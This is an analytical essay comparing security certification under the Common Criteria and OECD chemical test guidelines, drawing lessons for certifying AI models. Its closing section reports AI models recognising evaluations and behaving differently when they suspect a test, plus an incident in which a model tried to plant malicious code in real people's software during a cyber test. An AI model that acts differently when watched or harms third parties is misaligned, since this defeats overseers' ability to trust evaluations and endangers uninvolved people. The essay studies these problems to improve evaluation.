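In October 2002 Microsoft announced that Windows 2000 had received a level 4 certificate and promoted the result heavily, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003). Level 4 was the highest level that the members of the arrangement had agreed to recognise.

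The evaluators had used the Controlled Access Protection Profile. Shapiro's critique quoted the profile's description of its intended setting, a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needs protection against "inadvertent or casual attempts" to break in. The profile expressly excluded determined and well-funded attackers. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) pointed out that it was also limited to networks under a single management. In plain English, Shapiro wrote, customers should not connect the computer to the Internet, use email or install software from anyone they did not fully trust, though most people who bought Windows 2000 wanted to do all three.

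The evaluators may have followed all the rules, but the test had poor construct validity because it measured protection against careless colleagues, while buyers were worried about strangers.

Shapiro overstated some points. He wrote that a level 4 evaluation need not examine the software at all, but GAO's summary of that level includes testing and an independent search for vulnerabilities. He was also developing a rival operating system, which he expected to reach level 7. He did concede that the profile was the most complete available for operating systems and that commercial Unix systems were no better. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, replied that people often overstate what a level shows about security. Jarvis added that protection profiles were optional and had not caught on as their designers had probably hoped. A vendor could therefore choose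 a weak profile or none at all.

The weak profile stayed in use. In December 2005, TaoSecurity was still warning readers about the profile's assumptions when discussing newer Microsoft certificates. Two of the vendors that GAO visited around the same time had also used the profile.

### The ROCA flaw

RSA, a widely used method of encryption and digital signature, depends on two large prime numbers. A device publishes their product and keeps the primes secret, and RSA is secure as long as nobody can work out the primes from it. In January 2017 researchers from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and two partner institutions found that a software library on chips made by the German company Infineon used a flawed method to generate primes. The flaw became known as ROCA.

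In *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, Nemec, Sys and colleagues traced the flaw to a shortcut in how the library constructed primes, probably intended to save time. For a 512-bit key, each prime should have come from a pool of about 2^256 numbers, but the library used only about 2^99 of them. Keys of the usual length, 2048 bits, had the same kind of weakness. CRoCS, the discoverers' laboratory, estimated on its page *ROCA* (2017) that an attacker with only the public key could break a 2048-bit key for $20,000 to $40,000 in rented computing time, and a 1024-bit key for $40 to $80.

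Chips with this library were certified at EAL5+ (level 5 with some extra requirements), yet the flaw had gone unnoticed since at least 2012. Checking the random number generator would not have revealed the flaw, because the generator worked properly. Infineon also supplied only the library's compiled code for certification, not its source code, but that doesn't fully explain the failure, because the discoverers had even less access. They exported many keys from smart cards and noticed odd statistical properties in the numbers. An evaluator could have done the same. But a rulebook can only require evaluators to look for unknown flaws, as Patel observes. How hard they look depends on their skill, curiosity and remaining time.

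Nemec and colleagues found vulnerable keys for about 55% of a random sample of 130,152 Estonian citizens, who can use their identity cards for digital signatures and online voting. All 4,414 Estonian "e-residents" they sampled had vulnerable keys, as did the security chips in 10 of 41 laptop models. The laboratory had confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys by October 2017, and the researchers estimated that at least tens of millions of devices were affected.

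The flaw spread so far partly because a company that builds an identity card on a certified chip can rely on the chip's certificate instead of evaluating the chip again. This rule is sensible because it saves money. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) mapped these dependencies across 5,394 certified products. One chip with the flawed library supported 77 other products, directly or through intermediate ones, and about a dozen components supported more than 10% of all certified products. Every buyer of those products depended on a few laboratories having done their evaluations well.

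Warnings about the flaw were slow to reach some affected users. In June 2017 EU members received a memo naming two affected products, but Estonia's cards used a different certified chip with the same library. The Estonian government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before local elections with online voting. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) describe this episode in *sec-certs* and show that the certificates could have helped. They used software that reads the public documents to link 16 certificates directly to the flaw, and found 119 others that referred to those 16.

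### Cost, delay and effect

GAO's auditors heard much praise for the scheme in 2005 and 2006. American officials told them that evaluators found flaws in nearly every product and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. One laboratory had found documentation errors in all 90 products it had evaluated. Six of the seven vendors that GAO visited reported that evaluations had improved how they developed software.

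The people who gave these accounts had an interest in the scheme, and GAO found no data to check the accounts against. The scheme had not collected figures on flaws and fixes, partly because laboratories sign confidentiality agreements with vendors. A vendor could also deal with a flaw by withdrawing the faulty feature from the evaluation. The product would then pass, and customers would still receive the feature.

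Delay was easier to observe. Vendors needed about six months to prepare their documents before testing could begin. Of the 18 agencies that had bought certified products, 10 complained that those on the list were not the latest versions. An evaluation can take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, argued in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) that vendors should spend this money on improving the product instead. He offered no figures to show that certification had reduced spending on improvements.

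The sec-certs study is the best attempt so far to measure the effect. The researchers collected 5,356 certificates and automatically matched them to the US government's public database of software vulnerabilities. In a sample they checked by hand, 89% of the matches were correct. They found at least one known vulnerability for 362 certificates, or about 7%. Of these vulnerabilities, 59% became public after the certification date.

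They then examined whether products with higher levels did better, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 (higher levels always go with lower values) to 1. The correlation between level and number of vulnerabilities was −0.02, which is indistinguishable from no relationship. The correlation between level and average severity was −0.28, so the level accounts for roughly 8% (0.28 squared) of the variation in how products rank on severity. The correlation was somewhat stronger for two parts of the evaluation, the vendor's control over versions and components (−0.35) and the search for vulnerabilities (−0.34).

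Products certified at higher levels seem to have milder flaws, but the study can't show that the evaluation is the reason. Vendors that pay for a higher level may be more careful. The researchers also had to leave smart cards out of this analysis, because their makers rarely report flaws to the public database. Smart cards account for 72% of active certificates at level 4 and above, so the result is weak evidence about the products that evaluators examine most closely. The study did not compare certified products with similar uncertified ones, and a government would need that comparison to decide whether the requirement is worth its cost.

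### How a patch can invalidate a certificate

A certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration. The Windows 2000 certificate, for example, covered the system with Service Pack 3 and one additional patch. When a vendor publishes a new security patch, an administrator can either install it and run an uncertified version, or keep the certified version with a flaw that attackers now know about. A rule meant to improve security can therefore give a cautious administrator a reason to delay installing patches.

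The scheme has a procedure for extending a certificate to a slightly changed product without a full evaluation, but Patel notes that it moves much more slowly than attackers. These certificate updates also don't always address known vulnerabilities. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 updates for products in which somebody had found a vulnerability since certification. In one case, the vendor had changed the manual so that a vulnerable feature would stay switched off. Another update, issued three years after certification, repaired three flaws that had been public before the original certificate. Several vendors argued that the flaws lay outside the part of the product the laboratory had examined, and gave their reasons in a document the public cannot see.

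Even without installing a patch, administrators can easily take a product out of its certified configuration. The instructions for that configuration are often in a separate supplement that many administrators never see, and some settings may be lost after a restart. Patel suggests giving products a command that reports whether they are still in the certified state, as some cryptographic devices already have. Such a command is easy to add and would help people notice when a certificate no longer applied.

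### Laboratories that vendors choose and pay

Vendors choose the laboratory, negotiate the price and may return with their next product, so a laboratory known to be strict could lose business. Shapiro told Route Fifty that vendors were already "walking down the street to a second evaluator" when the first would not give them what they wanted. Mutual recognition makes this easier because vendors can use the most lenient laboratory in any member country that issues certificates, and every other member country will accept the result.

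Neither Shapiro nor Paller, who made a similar complaint about foreign laboratories, published figures. *Chain of trust* offers some indirect evidence that countries differ in strictness. When a smart card builds on an older certified chip, the German and Dutch schemes expect the chip to be reassessed at least every 18 months. Janovsky and colleagues found that about 1% of Dutch certificates relied on an older assessment, compared with 23% of German ones. Some reassessments may have gone unpublished, so the true gap could be smaller. The figures also compare national schemes rather than laboratories, but a vendor looking for an easy route can choose its scheme as well as its laboratory.

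Money also influences what the laboratory examines, because the vendor sets the boundaries of the evaluation. One company obtained a certificate for a network camera on the assumption that no attacker could connect to the camera's network. In another example described by Patel, researchers defeated a certified device for entering bank card PINs with a cheap attack that nobody in the evaluation had considered. They made a small hole in the case and reached an internal connection with a paperclip.

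The government reviewers are supposed to counteract these incentives, and laboratories must also pass regular accreditation checks. But reviewers are hard to find. The US scheme lost about ten of them in 2005, while the number of products under evaluation rose from about 20 in 2002 to 142 in early 2006. A new reviewer needed one to two years of training. The EU's AI Office could have the same difficulty.

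### The 2014 reform and the European scheme

In 2014 the members replaced their arrangement with a narrower one. They now recognise certificates only up to level 2, unless the evaluation follows a collaborative protection profile. Vendors, laboratories and governments write each profile together for one type of product, such as network devices, and specify the tests as well as the requirements. The United States went further and abolished the levels in its own scheme, where every product of a given type must now meet the same profile exactly.

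This makes certificates easier to compare and stops vendors from inventing undemanding claims. It would have helped with the Windows problem if the profile had specified realistic attackers. It would probably not have helped with ROCA. Under the new profiles, evaluators search public sources for known vulnerabilities and make some attempts to exploit them, at the level of an attacker with basic skills. ROCA was discovered by expert cryptographers who were looking for something that no public source mentioned.

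The EU still grades evaluations by depth, which the United States has stopped doing. The Commission adopted the EU's own scheme, the EUCC, in early 2024. It has applied since February 2025 and is replacing member states' national schemes. It uses the Common Criteria standard but has two levels of its own, "substantial" and "high", which depend on how capable an attacker the evaluators assume when they search for vulnerabilities. That is a more informative basis for a level than the amount of paperwork, and in the sec-certs study the search for vulnerabilities was among the parts of an evaluation most closely associated with milder flaws. Patel considers it an open question whether the European and American systems will converge or recognise less and less of each other's work.

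The 2014 reform came about twelve years after Shapiro published his criticism in 2002 and eight years after GAO's report of March 2006. ROCA cannot have prompted the reform, because it became public three years afterward. Changes to individual profiles have been much quicker. The American scheme issued a decision in 2015 on how to destroy secret keys in flash memory, where old copies are hard to erase, and another on key destruction in 2016. The members did not have to renegotiate their arrangement for either decision.

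By that measure the regime has adapted, at least in the content of its tests, but the practice of certifying one fixed version has hardly changed. Patel points out that critics of the American scheme of the 1980s already complained about slow evaluations and certified configurations that few customers used. "Ossification" only partly describes this, because it implies that a better method is available. People have suggested certifying a company's development process, or a small core of the product that rarely changes, but no scheme yet has a workable way to do either for software that changes every week.

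Defenders of the Common Criteria say it raised the minimum level of product security and ended duplicate national testing. The claim about testing is well supported, since a vendor in 2006 could use one evaluation in 22 countries. The claim about security is plausible, given how many products needed repairs before they passed, but the evidence is mainly what participants told GAO. Even Shapiro thought the scheme itself was sound and evaluation "no worse than any other inspection process". He objected to the cost and to the lack of customer feedback that might improve the process.

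### Certificates for AI models

Changing an AI model's weights, instructions, filters or available tools may alter the result of a safety test, much as changing the harness altered scores on ARC-AGI-3. A certificate for an AI model would therefore have to specify all four, and it would go out of date quickly. If an evaluation took four months and the developer updated the model every month, the version in use when the certificate arrived would be four updates newer than the one evaluated.

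Most customers reach a frontier model through the developer's own servers, so the developer can repair the model for everyone at once, and customers need not choose between a certified version and a safe one. But they may not be able to stay on the certified version even if they want to. A reasonable rule would let developers install safety repairs immediately, require them to repeat the automated tests within days, and suspend the certificate if they did not. Larger changes, such as new training that adds capabilities, would need a new evaluation. Without a rule like this, a developer who discovered a way around the model's safeguards would have a reason to postpone the repair until after the next inspection.

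The tests are also harder to specify. A laboratory can check each encryption method on a router's list, but nobody can list everything a language model might do. Patel doubts that anyone yet knows what a security requirement for a machine-learning component should state.

Levels for AI, including the proposed AI Assurance Levels, need a plain meaning from the start. A hospital would learn very little from "Level 4". It would learn more from a statement that five experienced testers with full access spent 20 days trying to obtain instructions for a biological weapon and failed, and that nobody tested the model as an agent. Such a statement is harder to advertise, but a buyer can see what the test left out. The statement should also describe the expected attackers, because a certificate based on the assumption of cooperative users would repeat the mistake of the Windows profile.

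Many AI products depend on a few base models, much as smart cards depend on a few chips. If the maker of a medical chatbot could rely on the base model's certificate, the maker would save a great deal of money, but any flaw the evaluators had missed would pass into every product built on that model. A public register of which products use which models would at least let officials warn the right people, which took months in Estonia's case.

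Regulators can still decide who hires the evaluators. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers choose their own external evaluators, and the AI Office's planned scoring system would not change that. A regulator could instead collect a fee from developers and choose the evaluators itself. This would be much easier to introduce now than after dozens of firms had built a business on being hired by developers.

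## OECD test guidelines for chemicals

In 1981 chemical regulators agreed to accept each other's test data, while each country still decides for itself how dangerous a chemical is. This is narrower than the recognition of security certificates, where countries accept another government's verdict on a product. The chemical agreement now covers 45 countries, and its 45-year history shows how long a laboratory test can stay in use once many governments have promised to accept it.

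### Mutual Acceptance of Data

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 member countries, publishes guidelines on how to test chemicals for effects such as eye irritation. It also publishes principles of good laboratory practice, which cover tasks such as calibrating equipment, handling animals and archiving records. On 12 May 1981, its Council adopted the decision on Mutual Acceptance of Data. Under it, as the OECD summarises it, a member country must accept a safety study from another member if the laboratory followed a test guideline and good laboratory practice. Seven non-member countries have also joined the system, according to the OECD's *Testing of chemicals*.

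The decision requires countries to accept such data but only recommends that they use the guidelines in their own testing. A country may therefore accept a study done by a newer method, but other countries do not have to accept it.

OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* estimated in 2019 that the OECD's chemical safety programme saves governments and companies about €309.5 million a year after costs. Pesticides account for about two-thirds of the savings. Companies introduce about 11 new pesticides a year, the tests for each cost €21.5 million, and a company sells in 3.5 world regions on average. The OECD assumed that without common methods, each region after the first would refuse 35% of the data:

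11 × €21.5 million × 2.5 × 0.35 ≈ €207 million

The 35% comes from surveys of companies, and nobody can observe what countries would refuse without the agreement. The OECD considers it cautious. If the true share were 10%, the saving on pesticides would fall to about €59 million, still far more than the programme's yearly cost of €8.4 million.

The OECD also estimated that the programme spares 32,702 animals a year, counting only tests of new industrial chemicals. Mutual acceptance spares about 22,800 of these, and shared methods for predicting a chemical's toxicity from its structure or from data on similar chemicals spare the rest.

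### Why companies stay with the old test

The rule that spares companies repeated tests also gives them a reason to avoid new ones. Suppose that a company has a cell-based test that predicts skin allergies better than the mouse test in the guidelines. Its home regulator accepts the result, but the company also wants to sell in two other regions. For industrial chemicals, the OECD assumed that a region would refuse 30% of data produced by a different method. If each of the two regions has a 30% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one does so is

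1 − 0.7² = 51%

The company would have to pay for the mouse test anyway, and its product would be months late. If it had started with the mouse test, neither region could have rejected its data over the choice of method. The real odds may be better or worse, since regulators influence one another and may resist an unfamiliar method more than a national variant of a familiar one. But the guideline test is the safe choice even when every regulator privately prefers the new one. Companies would face the same calculation under a European harmonised standard, though with only one regulator to convince.

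### The LD50 test

Guideline 401, part of the first set of guidelines in May 1981, described a test of how deadly a chemical is. Technicians gave groups of rats single doses of different sizes, counted the deaths over two weeks and estimated the LD50, the dose that would kill half the animals. Regulators used the result to decide which warning label a chemical needed.

In its guidance on the replacement tests, the OECD (2001) describes this test as the one critics attacked most heavily on animal welfare grounds. They objected mainly to the suffering it caused. *Proposal for the Updating of Three Guidelines and the Deletion of One* (2001) states that the original version was considered scientifically sound, but that its design had never taken avoidable suffering into account. In February 1987 the OECD reduced the number of animals per test from 30 to 20.

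The British Toxicology Society had proposed a gentler method, the fixed-dose procedure, in 1984. Technicians give a few animals a set dose and look for clear signs of poisoning instead of waiting for deaths. The OECD accepted it as Guideline 420 in July 1992 and added two more alternatives in 1996 and 1998. The fixed-dose procedure needs 5 to 9 animals, while the conventional test used 25, according to the Canadian Council on Animal Care's page *Acute Mammalian Oral Toxicity*.

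Guideline 401 nevertheless stayed in force for ten years after the first alternative. Member countries were not sure that the alternatives could supply all the data their regulators needed. In June 1999 they agreed in principle to delete the old test once they had revised all three alternatives. Unexpected questions about mixtures and legal issues then delayed the work, and experts did not reach consensus on the new texts until August 2000. The texts then had to pass through the national coordinators, a joint meeting of two chemicals committees, the Environment Policy Committee and the Council, in that order. The new versions took effect in December 2001, and the Council deleted Guideline 401 on 17 December 2002.

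After the deletion, mutual acceptance gave companies a strong reason to stop using the LD50 test, which it had previously helped to keep in use. Countries still accepted LD50 studies that had started before the deletion date, so nobody had to repeat an animal test on an old chemical. But a company that started one afterwards risked having to redo the work by another method.

Two of the three replacements still count dead animals, though far fewer of them. The European Commission's *Roadmap towards phasing out animal testing for chemical safety assessments* (2026) still recommends using "evident toxicity rather than lethality", 34 years after the OECD accepted a method that does this.

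### The rabbit eye test

John Draize, a toxicologist at the US Food and Drug Administration, published his eye test in 1944. A technician puts a chemical into one eye of a rabbit and over the following days grades the cloudiness of the cornea, the state of the iris, and the redness and swelling around them. The grades depend on the technician's judgement. In 1971 the toxicologists Carrol Weil and Robert Scala reported that when about two dozen laboratories tested the same substances, some rated a substance a severe irritant while others found it almost harmless. The OECD adopted the test as Guideline 405 in 1981, ten years after this evidence of a fault was reported.

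The OECD has accepted replacements gradually. In September 2009 it accepted a test on the corneas of slaughtered cattle (Guideline 437) and a similar one on chicken eyes. The cattle test can now identify chemicals that cause serious eye damage and chemicals that need no warning, but not the irritants in between. Guideline 492, from 2015, uses a layer of human cells that resembles the surface of the cornea, and identifies only chemicals that need no warning. Guideline 467, from 2022, combines several methods to cover more of the range. In June 2025 the OECD extended it to surfactants, the active ingredients of detergents, according to *OECD Releases 2025 Test Guideline Programme Updates* (Slankster-Schmierer, 2025), written for ICAPO, which represents animal protection groups at the OECD. ICAPO (2026) reports that the 2026 work plan includes a revision of Guideline 492B, another human-cell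 test.

Each new method spares some rabbits, but a company whose chemical falls outside the methods' limits can still use the rabbit test, which remains an accepted guideline. The OECD has made that test less cruel, for example by adding pain relief in 2012, and it now expects laboratories to consider existing evidence and other methods first.

### From guinea pigs to combined methods for skin allergies

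Chemicals that cause skin allergies first prime the immune system, then provoke a rash on later contact. The guinea pig tests in Guideline 406 cover both phases. The mouse test that largely replaced them, the local lymph node assay, covers only the first, according to *New Horizons in Skin Sensitization Assessment of Complex Mixtures*. Technicians apply a chemical to a mouse's ears and measure how fast immune cells multiply in the nearby lymph nodes. A threefold increase over untreated mice counts as positive. Researchers developed the assay in 1989, according to the review *The LLNA*, and the OECD adopted it as Guideline 429 in April 2002, after trials in several laboratories.

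Scientists understood the biology of skin allergies well enough to test several of its steps separately. A chemical that causes an allergy binds to proteins in the skin, skin cells react, and immune cells then carry the signal to the lymph nodes. Laboratories had non-animal tests for each of these steps, but regulators considered none of them sufficient on its own. In 2017 the United States, Canada and the EU began leading a project to combine them, and the OECD published Guideline 497 on 14 June 2021, according to ESTIV's *OECD has published new guidelines* (2021).

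The simplest method in Guideline 497 uses the majority result of three tests to decide whether a chemical sensitises skin. One measures how much of a protein fragment the chemical uses up, another measures how strongly human skin cells switch on a protective response, and the third checks whether human immune cells display either of two warning molecules. OECD's *Supporting document to Test Guideline 497 on Defined Approaches for Skin Sensitisation* (2026) explains how the method handles results close to a cut-off. In the protein test the cut-off is 6.38%, but any value between 4.95% and 8.32% counts as uncertain. If no two clear results agree, the method gives no answer. This leaves up to 17% of chemicals in need of more evidence, which is better than treating 6.3% and 6.5% as opposite results.

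| Test | Count from | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LD50 | Guideline 401, May 1981 | Deletion, December 2002 | 21 years 7 months |
| LD50 | First accepted alternative, July 1992 | Deletion, December 2002 | 10 years 5 months |
| Rabbit eye test | Guideline 405, May 1981 | First partial replacements, September 2009 | 28 years 4 months |
| Rabbit eye test | Guideline 405, May 1981 | Full replacement | None after 45 years |
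| Skin allergy, guinea pig to mouse | Mouse test developed, 1989 | Guideline 429, April 2002 | About 13 years |
| Skin allergy, mouse to non-animal | Start of the project, 2017 | Guideline 497, June 2021 | About 4 years |

The ten-year delay between the first alternative and the deletion of Guideline 401 is the hardest to excuse, because the OECD had already approved a method that used fewer animals and did not depend on killing them. The rabbit eye test has lasted 45 years partly because nobody has found a single replacement that works for the whole range of chemicals. The OECD finished Guideline 497 quickly because the component tests were already guidelines when the project began. The EU had also banned the sale of cosmetics tested on animals in 2013, so a large industry needed another way to show that its ingredients were safe. In all three cases, the pressure for change came mainly from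 concern for animals, and much less from evidence that the old test was failing to protect people.

### How a new method becomes a guideline

Validation starts by checking whether other laboratories can reproduce a method's results. The developer writes a detailed protocol and trains other laboratories to follow it. They all test the same chemicals without knowing which is which, and statisticians compare the results. A method that works only in its developer's laboratory fails this step. The rabbit eye test might have failed too if anyone had applied the step to it strictly.

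The developer then compares the method with reference data, usually from the animal test it is meant to replace. This comparison measures the method's sensitivity, which is the share of harmful chemicals it catches, and its specificity, which is the share of harmless ones it clears. Independent scientists review the whole study. Finally, the member countries must reach consensus, and their national coordinators comment on drafts, often more than once. For the latest addition to Guideline 497, the second round of comments ran from 25 November 2025 to 16 January 2026 (*Second commenting round on the draft Updated Test Guideline 497*, 2025), and the OECD published the new version in July 2026.

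These steps give a regulator in one country good reason to trust a study from a laboratory in another. They also cost money, and developers told the European Commission that a lack of funding for validation studies holds new methods back. The rules for validation are about 20 years old. ESTIV's *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods* forecasts a revision in 2027, with clearer criteria for when a method is ready.

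### Judging a new test by an old one

Comparing a new test with the old one works badly when the old test predicts harm to humans poorly. In the mid-1990s the British government and the European Commission tried nine possible replacements for the rabbit eye test on 60 chemicals, and none agreed with the rabbit results well enough. The rabbit results varied so much that even an excellent replacement would have had trouble matching them.

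Skin allergy tests provide a clearer case because human data exist. The immune-cell test in Guideline 497 seemed to miss many sensitisers among chemicals that dissolve much better in fat than in water. The OECD therefore warned users not to rely on negative results for chemicals with a log P above 3.5, which means that over 3,000 times as much of the chemical dissolves in octanol, an oily alcohol, as in water. But a chemical counted as missed when the mouse test was positive and the cell test was not.

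In *Reduced specificity for the local lymph node assay for lipophilic chemicals*, Natsch, Kleinstreuer and Asturiol (2023) compared the mouse test's results with two sets of human evidence. The first was results from patch tests on volunteers, which OECD experts had reviewed, and the second was a larger set of expert judgements that also drew on clinical experience.

| Human data | Chemicals | Positive in mice | Of these, not sensitisers in people |
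|---|---|---|---|
| Patch tests | Log P below 3.5 | 40 | 2 (5%) |
| Patch tests | Log P 3.5 or more | 11 | 5 (45%) |
| Expert judgements | Log P below 3.5 | 60 | 8 (13%) |
| Expert judgements | Log P 3.5 or more | 24 | 9 (38%) |

Of the 11 fat-soluble chemicals from the patch tests, 6 cause allergies in people. A perfect new test would flag those 6 and clear the other 5. The mouse test flagged all 11, so judged against it, the perfect test would have a sensitivity of 6/11, or 55%. A validation panel would probably reject it, while a test that reproduced every error of the mouse test would score 100%.

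When measured against the mouse test, computer programs that predict allergies from a chemical's structure lost only 1 to 5% of their sensitivity for fat-soluble chemicals, while the laboratory methods lost 17 to 29%. The OECD attributes the difference partly to the programs' training on data from mice and guinea pigs.

Denmark suggested instead that fat-soluble chemicals hardly dissolve in the watery liquid around the cells and so never reach them. But most of the chemicals the cell tests had apparently missed still poisoned the cells, so enough must have got in. Natsch and colleagues hypothesize that high doses of fat-soluble chemicals irritate the mouse's skin and make immune cells multiply without any allergy.

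Eleven chemicals is a small sample, and the larger dataset is less well documented. Natsch also works for Givaudan, a fragrance company with an interest in animal-free tests, although the two co-authors work for public bodies in the United States and the EU. They conclude only that, for these chemicals, a mouse test is not necessarily better than the cell test it is supposed to correct. The national coordinators had nevertheless carried the restriction over into Guideline 497 in 2021. A company with a correct negative result from the cell test can therefore be unable to rely on it, and turn to a mouse test that wrongly labels its chemical a sensitiser.

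Replacing the old reference with human data is difficult. The OECD's experts collected 2,277 patch-test results from more than 1,700 publications, but about 73% of the reliable ones were inconclusive about whether the chemical was a sensitiser, mainly because researchers had usually tested only one dose. Of 196 reference chemicals, the experts could classify 66 from human data, and only 11 of those were non-sensitisers. Few researchers would now expose volunteers to suspected allergens to classify more chemicals.

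### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The OECD announced 56 updates to its guidelines in June 2025. One update allowed more existing non-animal tests as components of Guideline 497, and another added a way to estimate the dose at which a chemical starts to cause allergies, which regulators need to set safe limits. The OECD also removed a skin model from two other guidelines because its maker had stopped selling it. Any rule that specifies a commercial product runs this risk, as would an AI evaluation that relied on one company's model as its grader.

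*OECD Releases 2026 Test Guideline Updates* (Slankster-Schmierer, 2026) reports that the July 2026 changes included two cell-based tests, one for genetic damage and one for effects on liver enzymes, and a second way to estimate the dose for Guideline 497. Regulators still have to adopt such methods. In December 2025 the European Union passed a regulation adding updated eye and skin allergy methods to its own list of accepted tests.

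In its June 2026 roadmap, the European Commission calls progress toward ending animal tests "too slow". Between 2015 and 2023, laboratories in the EU used more than 15 million animals for regulatory tests, almost 40% of them for chemical safety. The roadmap makes more than 30 recommendations but sets no final date for ending animal tests. It also requires new approaches to provide protection equivalent to that of established methods. If officials judge equivalence by how well results match those of animal tests, they will repeat the problem with fat-soluble chemicals. The Commission seems aware of this risk, because it plans a framework that would define an adequate level of protection directly.

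In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recommitted to ending tests on mammals by 2035. It had first set this goal in 2019, but the next administration cancelled the deadlines. The EPA also published a framework under which it prefers other methods to skin tests on live rabbits. In June it updated its list of accepted alternatives for the first time in five years and created a simpler process for nominating new ones. An inventor can now seek US acceptance of a method without waiting for 45 countries to agree, but a company that sells abroad still has to consider the other 44 countries' requirements.

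### One slow change for 45 countries

The best defence of the OECD system is that a change, once made, applies in every adhering country. A company that follows Guideline 497 correctly can use the data in all of them. Without a common guideline, the developer of the method would have to persuade each regulator separately, and a few reluctant regulators could force every company that exports to keep using the mouse test. Likewise, when the OECD deleted Guideline 401, new LD50 studies lost their guarantee of acceptance in all adhering countries at once.

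The record of additions supports this defence. By late 2001 the Council had adopted 93 new or updated guidelines in 20 years, and the pace has increased since. Deletions have been much harder, because a new guideline gives companies another option and burdens nobody, whereas deleting an old one may leave some regulator without data that its law requires. The OECD could therefore accept a better method long before it dropped a worse one, and companies that already had equipment and experience for the worse one could keep using it.

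The delays also have causes other than mutual acceptance. For effects such as damage to fertility or to organs after months of exposure, scientists still have no combination of non-animal tests that can replace the animal studies, so a country acting alone would have had to wait too. The LD50 test is a better case for judging what the international agreement itself contributed, because alternatives existed and the delay was still about ten years.

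### Mutual acceptance of AI evaluation results

Governments could agree to accept each other's AI evaluation results as evidence but still decide for themselves whether to allow a model's release. This would require less trust than accepting foreign certificates, and a country that was not satisfied with the evidence could ask for an additional test. Small countries would gain most, since few of them could afford to test a frontier model from scratch.

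Chemicals do not change between tests, so a pesticide study from 1995 still describes the same molecule. This is why the OECD can accept an old LD50 study that a company submits years after the OECD deleted the guideline. An AI evaluation result or certificate would hold only for the version tested, which the developer may replace within weeks. Much of the saving in chemicals comes from using one study in many markets for many years, whereas AI developers would save only by using a result in many markets.

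How much governments save by accepting each other's test results depends on the kind of test. Repeating an automated benchmark in a second country costs little and kills no animals, and the second run may expose a mistake in the first. Governments therefore have little reason to promise to accept each other's benchmark scores. They have more reason to share the results of a long uplift study with human volunteers, or of a red-teaming exercise that needed rare experts and confidential access to the model.

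For AI, governments could agree on the first of the OECD's two conditions, good laboratory practice, without the second, an approved test method. They could require evaluators to keep complete logs, report uncertainty and protect the held-out test set, and then accept results from any method that met these conditions. An evaluator with a better test would not have to wait for a guideline. Like the EU's state-of-the-art duty, this would require expert staff, and many regulators would prefer a list of approved methods. If there has to be a list, each method on it should have an expiry date, so that it is dropped unless governments agree to keep it. Expiry dates matter more for AI than they did for chemicals, because animal welfare campaigns helped to end the LD50 test and no comparable public movement will demand the retirement of an obsolete benchmark.

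Officials will also need something better than the old AI evaluations to judge new ones against. If they judged a new test for dangerous behaviour by how well it agreed with an established refusal benchmark, the new test would look worst on the models whose dangers the benchmark had missed. They could instead check both tests against models with deliberately planted flaws and against incidents from real use. Such cases will be scarce at first, as the human allergy data were, and a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

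## Behavioural tests and interpretability audits of AI models

A behavioural test evaluates an AI model only by its outputs and actions, whereas an interpretability audit examines its internal workings. Some auditors also study how the developer trained the model. Shared international rules would probably start with behavioural tests, as the International Network's first guide did, and companies might then neglect the other methods. Neglecting them would be a serious loss only if they can find important dangers that behavioural tests miss.

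### Evaluation awareness

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 2 December, gives the newest figures on how often models suspect a test. In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model follows the goals its developers intended. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (November 2025) had cited rates of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some experimental models. The tests differed, so these figures do not form a clear trend.

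A model can suspect a test without changing what it does. The result is misleading only if the model has this suspicion more often in tests than in real use and behaves differently when it does. Let a be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, s its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and n its rate in the others. Then

overall rate of misbehaviour = a × s + (1 − a) × n

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the runs where it suspects a test and 10% of the rest. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluation runs, evaluators will measure a misbehaviour rate of about 1.4%. If it suspects a test in only 10% of real conversations, it will misbehave in 9.1% of them, nearly seven times the measured rate. If it is equally suspicious in both settings, the two rates will match. AISI's 96% is the rate of suspicion in one test. Estimating misbehaviour in real use also requires knowing how often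 the model suspects a test there, and how often it misbehaves with and without that suspicion.

Researchers have tried to measure how awareness of being tested affects models' behaviour, with mixed results. Schoen and colleagues (2025) edited the written reasoning of OpenAI models. Removing remarks about being in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%, according to the newsletter *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights September 25*. However, a similar experiment on models with published weights found at most small effects on the models' answers (reviewed in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, 2026). The effect seems to depend on the model, so a regulator could not correct every score by the same amount.

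Awareness of being tested can also make behaviour worse. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation will have no consequences. During one of AISI's cyber tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in the software of real people unconnected with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so a mistaken belief does not fully explain the attacks. The investigators advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

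Newer models behaved better in the replays, but Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether the reason was better training or test awareness, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). More runs of the same test would not settle this, since models would score well under either explanation.

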